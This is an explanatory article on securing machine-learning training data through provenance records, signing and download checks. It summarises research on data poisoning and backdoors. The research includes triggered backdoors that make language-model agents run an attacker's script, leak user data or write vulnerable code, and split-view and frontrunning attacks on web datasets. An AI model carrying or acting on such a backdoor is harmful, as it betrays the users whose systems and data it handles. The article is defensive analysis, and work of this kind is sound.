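# Securing machine-learning systems through data management and dataset maintenance

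## Why training data is a security problem

A machine-learning model is a program that learns its behaviour from examples instead of following hand-written rules. To build a spam filter, engineers collect many messages, label which ones are spam, and run a training procedure that adjusts the model's internal numbers until its answers match the labels. Anyone who can change these examples, called the training data, can change what the model does without altering the program's code or breaking into the machine that runs it. Training data also arrives as files, and a malicious file can compromise the software that opens it. Protecting a model therefore requires controlling what enters its dataset and who handles it (data management), and continuing to look after the dataset once people rely on it (dataset maintenance).

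The problem is older than the current generation of AI. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) traces research on it back more than a decade to Biggio and colleagues, who used carefully crafted training points to raise the error rate of a support vector machine, a classic type of classifier. A later landmark, BadNets, produced models that behaved normally on clean inputs but reliably misread inputs carrying the attacker's mark. The newer evidence, most of it from 2025 and 2026, concerns how little bad data an attack needs and what that data can cause now that models run commands on people's computers.

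### From collection to training

A data pipeline is the chain of steps and software that collects, cleans and stores data and feeds it to training. A hypothetical team might train a classifier, a model that sorts records into categories, on 2,000,000 records bought from 40 suppliers, 50,000 from each. Many people and programs could change a record between a supplier's office and the finished model.

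| Step | What happens | Who can change the data |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | Suppliers deliver records; for web data, a program copies pages | Suppliers, the suppliers' own sources, anyone who can edit a copied page |
| Cleaning | Scripts drop duplicates and broken records and convert formats | Engineers, and the authors of the software they use |
| Labelling | People or other models attach the right answer to each record | Annotators, who are often contractors; whoever runs the labelling model |
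| Storage | The dataset sits on a server or in a cloud account | Administrators, and every person or program with permission to write |
| Training | The training program reads the records in batches | Engineers who select and mix the data |
| Fine-tuning | A smaller, specialised dataset adjusts a model that already works | Contractors, partners, publishers of ready-made datasets |
| Updates | New records, corrections and user feedback enter for the next round | Everyone above, and the users |

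Large language models go through a longer version of this training process. In pretraining, developers train the model on an enormous quantity of text, much of it from the public web. In post-training, they turn it into a usable product by showing it worked examples, training it on pairs of better and worse answers, and rewarding it for completing tasks that a program can check. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, describe the web text as largely uncurated and the post-training data as usually private and safe. The post-training data may be less safe than they suggest. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a survey of attacks, reports that malicious behaviour can enter through fine-tuning and adaptation as well as through data collection. It also lists dataset hubs, the public sites where developers download ready-made datasets, among the places where compromised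 components enter a trusted system.

### Four ways data does harm

Suppose that one of the 40 suppliers has slipped in 250 records designed to mislead the model. This is data poisoning, which means deliberately adding or altering training data to change what a model learns. The attacker may simply want the model to make more errors overall, or may want to plant a backdoor. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that the model learns from poisoned data and shows only when the input contains a chosen trigger, such as a word, a mark on an image or a style of formatting. A backdoored classifier passes ordinary tests because their inputs do not contain the trigger. The poison is also hard to find by reading the data. Only one in 8,000 of the team's records is poisoned, so a person who reads 1,000 records picked at random has about an 88% chance of seeing none of the poisoned ones.

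Good data can also be corrupted after it arrives. An intruder or a disgruntled employee may rewrite stored records or swap their labels. Web data can be corrupted even earlier. An attacker may replace the content behind a listed web address after the dataset's curator has looked at it (split-view poisoning), or make a malicious edit just before a scheduled snapshot of a site, so that the snapshot captures the edit before anyone reverts it (frontrunning poisoning). Tampering may have the same effect on the model as bad data from a dishonest supplier, but it requires a different defence. Comparing the file with a trusted earlier copy will expose tampering, but not data that was already bad when the supplier sent it.

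Some malicious data files target the software that reads them rather than the model. Certain formats can carry program code that runs when someone opens the file, and a deliberately malformed image or archive can exploit a bug in the library that decodes it. Either attack can give the attacker access to the computer and everything stored on it. Malware scanners are designed to catch these attacks but are poor at detecting backdoors. Microsoft's *detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) makes this distinction for model files, explaining that a backdoored model need not execute any malicious code because it has in effect learned an instruction to misbehave when its input contains a certain phrase.

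Training data can also leak. It may include medical notes, customer messages or passwords left in source code. A thief can copy the stored dataset, or query the trained model until it repeats parts of that data. Poisoning can make such leaks worse, so permission to add data may also give an attacker a way to extract it. *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* (2026) cites work by Tramèr and colleagues on this kind of poisoning, but notes that such attacks assume the attacker can inject data and knows in advance what to look for.

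### The terms of defence

Provenance is the record of where data came from, who handled it and what they did to it. If the invented team keeps this record for every row, it can pull out all 50,000 rows from a suspect supplier in one operation. Without it, the team cannot tell which rows came from that supplier and has to search all 2,000,000 for the 250 bad ones.

A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and it changes if any part of the file changes. A digital signature is a code that proves which key holder approved a file and that the file has not changed since. The signer creates it with a secret key that only they should have. An attacker who can replace a file on a server can often replace the hash published next to it with one that matches the new file, but cannot produce a valid signature for that file without the key.

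A dataset version is an identifiable state of a dataset that people can retrieve unchanged. Pinning means requesting a dataset by the identifier of an exact version rather than by a name whose contents can change. Access control is the set of rules and mechanisms that determine who or what may read, change or approve data. Vulnerability management is the recurring work of listing software, finding and ranking its weaknesses, fixing them and checking the fixes. In a data pipeline, it applies to every program that opens, converts or stores a file.

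All of these measures could work correctly and the 250 records would still get in, because the supplier had permission to deliver, the hash matches, the signature is genuine and the software has no known flaw. In such a case, the measures mostly help to narrow the search and restore a clean state. It therefore matters a good deal whether 250 records in 2,000,000 can have any effect.

### How many poisoned documents are enough

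Earlier studies of pretraining assumed that an attacker controls some percentage of the data. When a model is trained on hundreds of billions of words, even a small percentage is too much text to plant in practice, which suggested that large models were fairly safe.

In October 2025, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues) tested the assumption with the largest pretraining poisoning experiments up to that time. The researchers, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained language models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They trained each size on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, a standard ratio for getting the most out of a given amount of computing. The largest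 models were trained on about 260 billion tokens, over 20 times as many as the smallest. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each training set. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double the usual amount of text, and ran every configuration three times, for 72 models in all.

The poisoned documents were designed to make a model write normally until it encountered a trigger, a fixed string of characters, and then produce gibberish. Each document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred randomly drawn tokens. The researchers tested the attack by comparing the perplexity of the model's output with and without the trigger. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is, token by token, and they took a rise of more than 50 as a sign of visibly degraded text. With 250 poisoned documents,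 the rise exceeded 200 by the end of training at every model size, but with 100 they saw no successful attack.

Those 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's. The attack worked about as well on the largest model, even though the share was more than twenty times smaller.

Souly and colleagues then tested whether this was true only of attacks that produce gibberish. They took a half-trained copy of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and continued its training with poison that made it switch from English to German after a trigger. Across poisoning rates from 0.1% to 5%, success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. The attack needed more examples when many were packed into the same training batch, perhaps because the model then took fewer separate learning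 steps on the poison. The number of poisoned examples was also the main factor in fine-tuning, for which developers often obtain data from outside contractors, whom an attacker could conceivably infiltrate. In these experiments, the poison taught Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests when a trigger followed them and to refuse otherwise. Raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had minimal effect on the attack, and experiments with GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service had similar results.

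A backdoor that makes a model produce gibberish does limited harm, however. The researchers chose gibberish because they could measure it during pretraining, and they left open whether more complicated behaviours need more poisoned documents. They did not test whether the pretraining backdoors survive realistic post-training, and in the language-switching experiment further training on clean data gradually weakened the backdoor. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reasonably concludes that the result makes poisoning through the data pipeline more plausible but does not prove that 250 documents could teach a frontier model to exfiltrate data. The invented team trains a classifier, not a language model, and the poisoning study does not settle how many bad records such a classifier can tolerate, so the figure of 250 in that example is illustrative,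 though plausible.

### Why adding clean data is a weak defence

If an attack needs a fixed share of the data, adding clean data is a defence because it raises the number of bad records the attacker needs. That number is *pN*, where *p* is the necessary share and *N* is the size of the dataset. An earlier pretraining study by Zhang and colleagues assumed a share of 0.1%. At that share, an attacker would need 2,000 bad records in a dataset of 2,000,000, so the supplier with 250 would fall well short. If the team doubled the dataset, the attacker would need 4,000.

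If the attack needs a fixed number *k* of poisoned records, the dataset size *N* doesn't affect whether it works. The team can double its dataset to 4,000,000 records, which cuts the poisoned share from 0.0125% to 0.00625%, and the backdoor will work as before. The team may even be worse off, because the bad records are now twice as rare and so harder to find. If the new data came from 40 more suppliers, there are also 40 more organisations that an attacker could bribe or break into. Souly and colleagues make the same point about web text: the opportunities to plant a document grow with the dataset, while the number of documents required hardly changes. According to *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), the International AI Safety Report of 2025 also cites the finding to counter the intuition that larger datasets dilute the risk.

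A plausible reason is that clean data does not contain the trigger. A million ordinary documents give the model no examples of the trigger followed by normal behavior, so training on them does little to weaken the association between the trigger and the bad behavior. Larger models also learn from fewer examples, which may offset any dilution that does occur.

This reasoning suggests that dilution might still work against poison without a rare trigger, and some evidence supports this. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) studied a subtler attack, in which fine-tuning examples that look harmless give the model a hidden bias in favor of some target, such as a country or a religion. When they varied the mixture, 2,000 poisoned examples among 3,000 clean ones worked just as well as 4,000 among 6,000. Both mixtures were 40% poison, and the attack's success depended on that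 percentage rather than the absolute count. To reach the same share, an attacker would have to control 800,000 of the invented team's records, the entire output of 16 suppliers. The near-constant number is therefore a finding about certain triggered backdoors, not a general law of poisoning.

### From bad text to bad actions

An agent is a language model that runs commands, edits files and calls other programs. A backdoor in an agent can directly damage the machine the agent works on, and research in 2026 has largely shifted to backdoors of this kind.

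Hu and colleagues tested whether poisoning survives post-training, a question the 2025 study had left open. They pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of which was poison meant to make the models download and run a script from the attacker's address. They then post-trained each model on clean data to make it a command-line agent. With an ordinary-looking trigger, a file path that included a particular company's name, the largest agent issued the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test prompts. The rate was 51.9% for the middle model and 13.1% for the smallest. For the largest model, the rate had been 92.0% after the first stage of post-training, so the later stages did essentially nothing to remove the behaviour. The poisoned models scored about the same as clean ones on ordinary benchmarks.

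The attack used roughly 500,000 poisoned documents, though, far more than 250. With a rare string of characters as the trigger, the agent issued the command on 20% of prompts. When the researchers cut the number of poisoned documents to 2,500, the same trigger worked on 1.4% of prompts. That result comes from a single training run, and 20 times as many poisoned documents gave only 0.8%, so the exact figures deserve little weight. The results suggest that a backdoor planted in pretraining can survive clean post-training, and that reliably planting a harmful action takes far more poisoned documents than planting gibberish does. Because all the models were trained on the same amount of text, the experiment can't show whether planting an action depends on the number of poisoned documents or on their share of the training data.

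An attacker who can alter the fine-tuning data can more directly train a model to misbehave when a trigger appears in its input. *Malice in Agentland* (2025) reports that poisoning 2% of the recorded agent sessions used for training was enough to make an agent leak confidential user information more than 80% of the time when the trigger was present. In *Poison with Style*, the trigger was the formatting of a programmer's code, which editing software often applies automatically. The poisoned models wrote vulnerable code 95% of the time, with hardly any loss of normal performance.

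Microsoft researchers extended this line of work to coding agents in November 2026. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), a post on the company's security blog, described how poisoned datasets and poisoned model checkpoints (saved copies of a trained model) can lead to remote code execution, meaning that an outsider can run programs on the victim's machine. In *Kerkoporta*, a research paper from the same month that shares three authors with the post, Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two open models on agent sessions, some of which paired a trigger with a harmful action. The trigger could be anywhere in the material the agent reads, such as a file it opens during an unrelated task. The model then issued a valid tool request, which the surrounding software carried out like any other. The researchers tested three of these software environments and three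 kinds of harm, to the confidentiality, integrity and availability of the user's system. The attack succeeded in up to 96.2% of cases.

Fine-tuning on poisoned data made the models worse at programming, which a careful user might notice. Reinforcement learning on clean tasks then restored most or all of the lost ability but left the backdoor in place. Some of the resulting models scored higher than the clean originals on standard benchmarks, so a developer choosing a model by its scores would have had a reason to pick a compromised one.

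In this experiment the attacker controlled both the data and the training method, and published the finished model. A supplier who can only contribute records has much less power, so the 96.2% should not be assumed to apply to that case. The poisoned sessions also had to include written reasoning in which the model acknowledged the trigger. Without that reasoning the attack nearly disappeared, and a dataset reviewer could find such text. When the attacker ran reinforcement learning on clean tasks, it repaired the model's skill but left the backdoor in place, so a developer who had unknowingly fine-tuned on poisoned data could not count on the same training to remove the backdoor.

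## Recording where data came from

Later training may not remove a backdoor, so a team that discovers bad data needs to know which models were trained on it. The team can find this out only from records it made beforehand, preferably on the day each file arrived.

### Building the inventory

Recording where data came from starts with a list of every dataset in use, including test sets, fine-tuning sets, labels from contractors and, as far as the team can find out, the datasets behind any pretrained model it builds on. Small files are the easiest to forget, such as a few hundred examples that an engineer added to fix a particular error. Comparing the list with the file paths in the training scripts will catch many of these.

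For each dataset, the team then records its source, when it was collected and by which person or program, its licence, every transformation since, and a cryptographic hash. The team should compute the first hash when the file arrives, before anyone cleans it, and another after each transformation. Here is a complete record for one of the invented team's 40 suppliers, with the hashes shortened.

| Field | Entry |
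|---|---|
| Dataset | Supplier 17, first delivery: one CSV file, 50,000 records |
| Source | Supplier 17's customer database, which two call centres fill |
| Collection time | Supplier exported the records on 2 June 2026; team received the file on 9 June 2026 at 14:20 UTC |
| Collector | Supplier 17's data office; J. Ortiz downloaded the file for the team |
| Licence | Contract 2026-17: training allowed, resale forbidden; full text saved beside the data |
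| Transformations | 10 June: cleaning script 1.4 converted dates and removed names (50,000 records in, 50,000 out). 12 June: merging script 2.0 added the records to training set version 3 and kept the supplier's number in every row |
| SHA-256 hash on arrival | 7c1e…a94f |
| SHA-256 hash after cleaning | e03b…52d7 |

Supplier 17 is the one that slipped in the 250 poisoned records. Every entry in the table is nevertheless correct.

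The record count is worth checking because it can reveal a mismatch between a dataset and its documentation. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (2026) describes a benchmark, TukaBench, whose public release held 300 items in Hausa although its paper described 986. The citation and repository both looked normal, so only someone who counted the items in the release would have noticed. The licence text is also worth checking, because a dataset can carry a licence label without including the text. In *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) examined 1,015 datasets labelled with common permissive licences and found that 96.5% lacked the full text that those licences require. A team that copies only the label may later be unable to show what it had permission to do.

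### Formats for the record

A spreadsheet is enough for a team's private records, but the records for a published dataset need a format that people outside the team, and preferably programs, can read. Four kinds of format are in use, and records in some are much easier to falsify than in others.

| Format | What it captures | Finest level of detail | Can someone forge it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datasheet for a dataset | Written answers about purpose, contents, collection, processing, uses, distribution and maintenance | Usually the whole dataset | Yes, anyone who can edit the document |
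| Croissant | Files, fields, licence and creators in machine-readable form, with optional provenance | A single value | Yes, anyone who can edit the description, including its hashes |
| Bill of materials (CycloneDX, SPDX) | The models, datasets and software in a system, and the links between them | Usually the whole dataset | Yes, unless the issuer signs it |
| Content credentials (C2PA) | The origin and editing history of an image, video or other file | One file | Harder, because the issuer signs it, but researchers have found ways |

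Gebru and colleagues first proposed datasheets in 2018. Datasheets work well for someone carefully deciding whether to use one dataset, but are awkward for a developer who combines hundreds. Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2023) therefore built a tool, described in *The Data Provenance Initiative*, that generates a searchable summary of sources and licences for a whole collection.

Croissant comes from MLCommons, a consortium that develops shared standards for machine learning. The *Croissant Format Specification* (2026) requires a name, description, licence, creator, publication date, web address and list of files for each dataset. It recommends recording provenance with PROV-O, an existing web standard that links data to the processing steps that produced it and the people or programs responsible. A publisher can use this to record which web crawl a file came from or which annotator labelled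 a particular row. File hashes are optional. The specification strongly recommends them for versioned datasets but advises against them for files that will keep changing, where a malicious change is easiest to mistake for a routine update.

A software bill of materials is a list of everything in a program, and the G7 (2026) has published minimum contents for an AI version. In an example from CycloneDX, a widely used format for these lists, the training dataset is a separate component that the model's entry refers to. SPDX, another widely used format, is gaining similar entries for datasets and models. Most such lists contain whatever the publisher chose to declare, but a few tools go further. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) mentions AIBoMGen, which writes the list during training, includes hashes of the datasets and signs the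 result.

Content credentials are signed statements attached to a media file, following a specification from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group. A camera can sign a photograph at capture, and editing software can add a signed note of each change. However, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that most images collected from the web lack these credentials because screenshots, re-encoding and most upload systems strip them. A missing credential therefore does not indicate whether an image is genuine.

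The credentials that survive are also less secure than their signatures suggest. Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, analysed recent versions of the specification and found that an attacker could replace the timestamp without detection. Programs that check credentials are also not required to confirm that a certificate is still valid. A photographer showed how to make a Nikon camera sign an AI-generated image. Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025, but months later one of Adobe's checking tools still reported the signature as valid.

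### The provenance graph

Records are more useful when each one links to the records of its inputs. These links form a provenance graph, in which every file or model is a point and an arrow runs from each input to each output made from it. In the invented team's graph, 40 arrows run from the suppliers' files to 40 cleaned files, 40 more run from the cleaned files to training set version 3, and one runs from the training set to the classifier. The arrows can never form a loop, because no file or model can be made from itself.

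If Supplier 17 reports a break-in, the team follows the arrows forward from that supplier's file to every dataset and model built from its records, which gives a definite list of affected models. If instead the classifier starts to malfunction, the team follows the arrows backward from the model. This search gives only candidates, in this case all 40 suppliers, and the team needs other evidence to choose among them.

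Such a graph most easily loses its value at the merging step. If the merging script had dropped the supplier's number from each row, the graph would still show that the training set contained Supplier 17's records, but nobody could identify and remove them. The team would have to rebuild the set from the other 39 files, if it had kept them.

In *Don't Trust the Label*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2026) traced a graph of this kind from datasets and models on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing them, to applications on the code-sharing site GitHub. They found 243 models and 1,709 applications downstream of ImageNet-1K, a popular image dataset. They also traced all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a language model that 1,656 applications use, back to 21 declared training datasets, nine of which had no declared licence. But only 7.1% of models on Hugging Face declare their training datasets, so if someone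 found poisoned data in ImageNet-1K, 243 would be a minimum count of the models exposed to it.

### Signing the graph

An ordinary provenance graph is only as reliable as the people who can edit it, and an intruder who swaps a dataset can also rewrite its record. *Preventing Machine Learning Poisoning Attacks Using Authentication and Provenance* (Stokes, England and Kane, 2021) proposes a system called VAMP to prevent this. VAMP adapts an earlier Microsoft design for authenticating news photographs and video.

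1. The dataset's creator computes hashes of the data and labels. One hash is enough for a small file. For a large one, the creator can hash each batch separately so that the training program can check batches as it reads them.
2. The creator puts the hashes in a manifest, a small file that also identifies the dataset, and signs it. A certificate from an outside authority ties the signing key to a named organisation.
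3. The manifest goes inside the dataset, beside it or into an online database. The service can also write it to a distributed ledger, a shared log that preserves the order in which manifests appeared.
4. The suppliers of the training software do the same for their code and packages.
5. Before training, the model's builder checks each signature and recomputes each hash.
6. After training, the builder signs a manifest for the model. This contains pointers back to the manifests of the datasets, the software and any earlier model that the builder started from.

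Anyone who receives the model can check its manifest and follow the pointers back to the original sources. To find what was built from a dataset, an investigator would search the database for every manifest that points to it.

This would expose any change to a dataset between signing and training, if the builder does the checks. The design assumes that the computers, the manifest service, the ledger and the certificate authorities are all secure. The builder also writes the pointers, so a dishonest builder could train on an extra dataset and leave it out of the manifest. Stokes and his co-authors implemented VAMP as a web service on Microsoft's Azure cloud, but the paper reports no trial against an attacker and no speed measurements.

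*Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) describes a system that relies less on the builder's honesty. The Intel researchers assumed that the company running the training, the site hosting the data and even the model's producer might cheat. They therefore made software inside the pipeline record what happens, and ran the pipeline in a trusted execution environment, a part of a computer that the processor isolates from everything else on the machine. This environment can produce signed evidence of which software is running.

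When a dataset enters the pipeline, the Atlas client hashes it and calls a verification service to check it. The service confirms that the expected parties signed the record and that the hash matches a known good value. It then examines the evidence from earlier processing steps and follows the chain of records as far back as the user's policy requires. If the dataset passes, the pipeline runs inside the protected environment while the client logs the operations and settings. At the end, the client hashes the output and signs a record of the whole step with a key that the protected hardware generated.

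That signed record also contains the hash of the record for each input. Changing an old record would alter its hash and break the link to every later one. The client sends the records to a transparency log, where people can add entries but cannot change old ones without being detected. The log uses a Merkle tree, a structure also used in signing dataset versions.

The researchers tested Atlas on two fine-tuning jobs, one with BERT, an older language model, and one with BGE reranker, a model that sorts search results by relevance. In preliminary tests, Atlas added less than 8% overhead to training in every case, mostly from producing the manifests. Caching and parallel checks cut verification time by up to half.

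These numbers are encouraging, but the trial was small. The researchers evaluated security by reasoning about how the design would meet each threat, and they staged no attacks. They also acknowledge that hardware support for producing this kind of evidence on graphics processors and other accelerators is still a problem. Developers train large models mainly on these chips, so the 8% figure can't be applied to a large training run.

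### How complete the records are

The best-known audit of dataset records is by Longpre and colleagues, who examined 1,858 text datasets from 44 popular fine-tuning collections. They compared the licences shown on three websites with those the datasets' creators had stated in papers and repositories. The licence was missing for 72% of the datasets on GitHub, 69% on Hugging Face and 70% on Papers with Code. After the researchers searched by hand, it was missing for only 30%. In most cases where a site showed no licence, then, the creator had chosen one but it was not recorded where people download the data.

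The audit also reports that 66% of the Hugging Face licences it analysed belonged in a different category of permitted use. This figure evidently counts missing labels as well as wrong ones. According to the paper's breakdown, Hugging Face showed a licence for 569 of the datasets, and the category differed from the researchers' finding for 309 of those, which works out to 54%. People often made the error by applying the licence for a project's code to its data.

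More datasets now come with some documentation, although much of it is thin. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold, 2026), the most recent count, found 1,028,533 public datasets on Hugging Face in September 2026, of which 71.1% had a dataset card, the page that describes a dataset. The count covers only whether a card existed. For the contents of cards, the paper cites Kapitsaki's analysis of 11,682 cards of popular datasets, of which 3.47% described the source data. It also cites work by Stalnaker and colleagues, in which 27.6% of datasets declared a licence in machine-readable form. For security, the 3.47% is the most worrying figure, since an investigator would need to know the source first.

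Machine-readable formats for describing datasets have spread quickly, but they haven't closed this gap. The Open Data Institute counts more than 800,000 datasets on Hugging Face alone with metadata in one such format, Croissant. A platform can generate the basic description from a dataset's files, but it can't determine from them who collected the data or how. *CroissantMiner* (Arda, Yavuz and colleagues, 2026) examined 602 papers introducing datasets for that information. On average, the papers documented 64% of Croissant's 30 fields. Over 99% named the creator, but fewer than a quarter gave the collection period. A team would need those dates to judge whether an attacker changed a web page before or after someone copied it.

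Bills of materials have similar gaps. Erfan and colleagues generated one for each of 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads, using a standard tool that draws on what the publisher has posted. The average completeness score was 54 out of 100. About 73% of the bills included a licence, and 39% named at least one dataset. The tool cannot add facts that the publisher left out, so rules that merely require a bill of materials may produce many well-formatted but incomplete files.

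Information also disappears as data moves from one project to the next. Licences are a convenient way to measure this loss because they are supposed to stay with the data. Jewitt and colleagues traced 232,270 routes from dataset to model to application, and 62.3% included at least one item without a declared licence. Among routes with a licence at every stage, share-alike terms, which require people to pass on the same conditions, reached the application only 4.7% of the time. These routes come from popular projects that disclose their data, and the researchers could not determine whether undisclosed routes are better or worse.

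### True records of bad data

The main objection to relying on provenance is that it shows who supplied the data, not whether the data is true. VAMP and Atlas would both accept Supplier 17's file, because its provenance record is accurate. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) similarly notes that a credential claiming that a person made an image can be cryptographically valid even if an AI model generated it. *Signing Right Away* (2025) points out that signing software on an ordinary device cannot check that a picture it receives came from the camera.

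The objection is correct, so a signature should not be treated as evidence of quality. The usual reply is that an accurate record of where bad data came from still narrows the search. In the earlier example, a reader checking 1,000 records from the invented team's full dataset had about a 12% chance of coming across a poisoned one. If the team has reason to suspect Supplier 17 and the reader checks 1,000 of that supplier's records instead, the chance rises above 99%. The team could also delete all 50,000 of the supplier's records unread. It would lose 2.5% of its data, nearly all of it harmless, but it would remove the poison without having to identify the bad records.

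This defence depends on having a suspect supplier. Without one, reading 1,000 records from each of the 40 suppliers is no more likely to find the poison than reading 40,000 records at random. Some screening methods use source records to identify a suspect. An attacker can also weaken the defence by spreading the poison across suppliers. If the 250 poisoned records had come through all 40, about six from each, deleting one supplier's data would have removed almost none of them.

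Provenance also helps to assign responsibility. If Supplier 17 signed its delivery and the hash still matches, the bad records were in the file when it left the supplier, and the team can stop looking for an intruder among its own staff. The supplier has to investigate next, and a contract can require it to do so. This doesn't prove the supplier guilty, since one of its call centres may have deceived it or someone may have stolen its key.

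The copyright disputes over Books3, a dataset of 196,640 books from a pirate library, show that a dataset's origin can have real consequences. Books3 circulated under a permissive licence that its distributors had no right to grant, and Jewitt and colleagues recount that this licence did not protect the companies that used the dataset. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a case over its acquisition of pirated books, because liability depended on where the copies had come from. It is harder to hold anyone responsible for poison in data from the open web. If the record leads to a page that an anonymous visitor edited, the team can remove the page from its data but has nobody to pursue.

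## Checking external data when it is downloaded

For data from the open web, the source in a provenance record is often just a web address. The content at that address can change, so two people who download the same dataset in different years may get different data.

Many image datasets are lists of web addresses, each paired with a caption or label, because copyright and hosting costs discourage publishers from distributing the images themselves. The user runs a program that visits every address and saves whatever the server returns. *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (2025) describes datasets released in this form and notes that an address's owner can replace the image or take it down. If the owner replaces it, users who download the dataset afterward get the new image with the old caption.

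Links in these lists stop working even without an attacker. *Towards More Realistic Membership Inference Attacks on Large Diffusion Models* (2023) found that about 10% of the links it tried in LAION-5B, a list of billions of captioned images, were dead. *A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions* (2026) crawled DataComp, another large list, and got a file from 76.1% of the addresses but a usable image from only 39.6%, mainly because the crawl rejected small images. Web archives can fill few of the gaps. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) looked for 1,000 addresses that had failed to download and found records of only 21.3% in the Wayback Machine, the largest public archive of old web pages.

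A downloaded file may not be the original. *Theia* (2026), which rebuilt a set of 100,000 images from a list called Incidents1M, had to guard against error pages delivered as image files. It kept a file only after verifying that the download was complete, but this check would also accept a complete download of a different image.

### Buying expired domains

Carlini and colleagues (2023) showed how cheaply an attacker could exploit this. Website owners rent their domain names by the year. When an owner stops paying, anyone can register the name and choose what every address under it returns. The attacker doesn't need access to the dataset's publisher or to the people who download it.

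The researchers used two data centres to look up every domain in ten image datasets, once in May and once in August 2022. They counted a domain as expired only if all four lookups returned an error saying that it did not exist, and as buyable if a registrar (a company that sells domain names) also offered it for sale. They excluded names that speculators already held. To estimate what a given budget could buy, they ranked the buyable domains by images per dollar and added up the images from the top of the list until the budget was spent.

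The table gives the figures from the published version of 2024, which uses domain prices from July 2023.

| Dataset | Images (millions) | On expired domains | Minimum share $1,000 could buy | Hashes of the images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B-en | 2,323 | 0.29% | 0.01% | Added after the study |
| LAION-2B-multi | 2,266 | 0.55% | 0.02% | Added after the study |
| LAION-1B-nolang | 1,272 | 0.37% | 0.02% | Added after the study |
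| COYO-700M | 747 | 1.51% | 0.10% | Perceptual hashes only |
| LAION-400M | 408 | 0.71% | 0.05% | Added after the study |
| Conceptual 12M | 12 | 1.19% | 0.12% | Added after the study |
| Conceptual Captions 3M | 3.3 | 1.04% | 0.08% | Added after the study |
| VGG Face | 2.6 | 3.70% | 0.17% | None |
| FaceScrub | 0.10 | 4.51% | 0.61% | Already present |
| PubFig | 0.06 | 6.48% | 0.32% | Already present |

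The first version of the study assumed a budget of $10,000, enough to control at least 0.02% to 0.79% of the images, depending on the dataset. For $60 a year, an attacker could control at least 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images. That is close to the share of the invented team's records that Supplier 17 poisoned, which was 0.0125%. Older datasets were generally more vulnerable, but COYO-700M was already vulnerable on the day it was released, because some domains had lapsed during the nearly one year it took to collect.

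The attack can only reach people who download the images after the attacker buys the domains, so it matters only if people keep using old lists. To find out whether they do, the researchers bought six expired domains from each dataset and logged the requests they received. They counted a visitor as downloading the dataset only if it requested at least 90% of the listed addresses on those domains and at least half of its requests there were for listed addresses. They counted over 800 downloads in six months. Their server answered every request with an error, so nobody received poisoned data.

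They also tested whether so few images could affect a model. In their own copy of LAION-400M, they replaced 1,000 images for each target, all from domains that cost at most $1,000 in total. This kind of attacker cannot edit captions, so the chosen images already had captions containing the necessary words. The trained model misclassified the target picture in 60% of cases. In a second test, a safety filter flagged harmless pictures as explicit in 90% of cases. Each test had only ten targets, so the percentages are rough. The 1,000 images are a small fraction of what $60 could buy.

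To check whether anyone had already done this, the researchers searched for domains that had changed hands since a dataset's release and now returned different images. They had the original images for Conceptual Captions 3M and found one such domain, which a speculator was using to show advertisements. For LAION-400M, they had only numerical summaries of the original images. Judged by these summaries, 183 million images had changed by August 2022. The researchers inspected a few thousand domains, including the 700 with the most changes, and found nothing malicious.

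This is fairly good evidence that nobody carried out a large, crude attack on those two datasets in 2022. The search would have missed a malicious owner who had always held the domain, or a small attack outside the sample. A careful attacker could also have hidden malicious changes among the many ordinary ones.

### Editing a page just before the snapshot

Unlike split-view poisoning, which requires lasting control of an address, frontrunning poisoning needs only a few minutes if the attacker knows when to act. Carlini and colleagues studied frontrunning on Wikipedia, where editors revert much of the vandalism within minutes. However, developers usually train on snapshots of Wikipedia rather than the live site.

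The English Wikipedia produced two snapshots a month. Programs copied the articles in order of ID number, at nearly the same speed each time, and the site published the start time. An article's position in the previous snapshot therefore predicted when the programs would copy it next, usually to within about half an hour.

An attacker has to edit a page shortly before the program copies it, so that nobody has time to revert the change. The researchers estimated from 18 months of edits that about a third of reversions took more than an hour. They combined these delays with the uncertainty in the copying times and concluded that an attacker could poison 6.5% of English articles.

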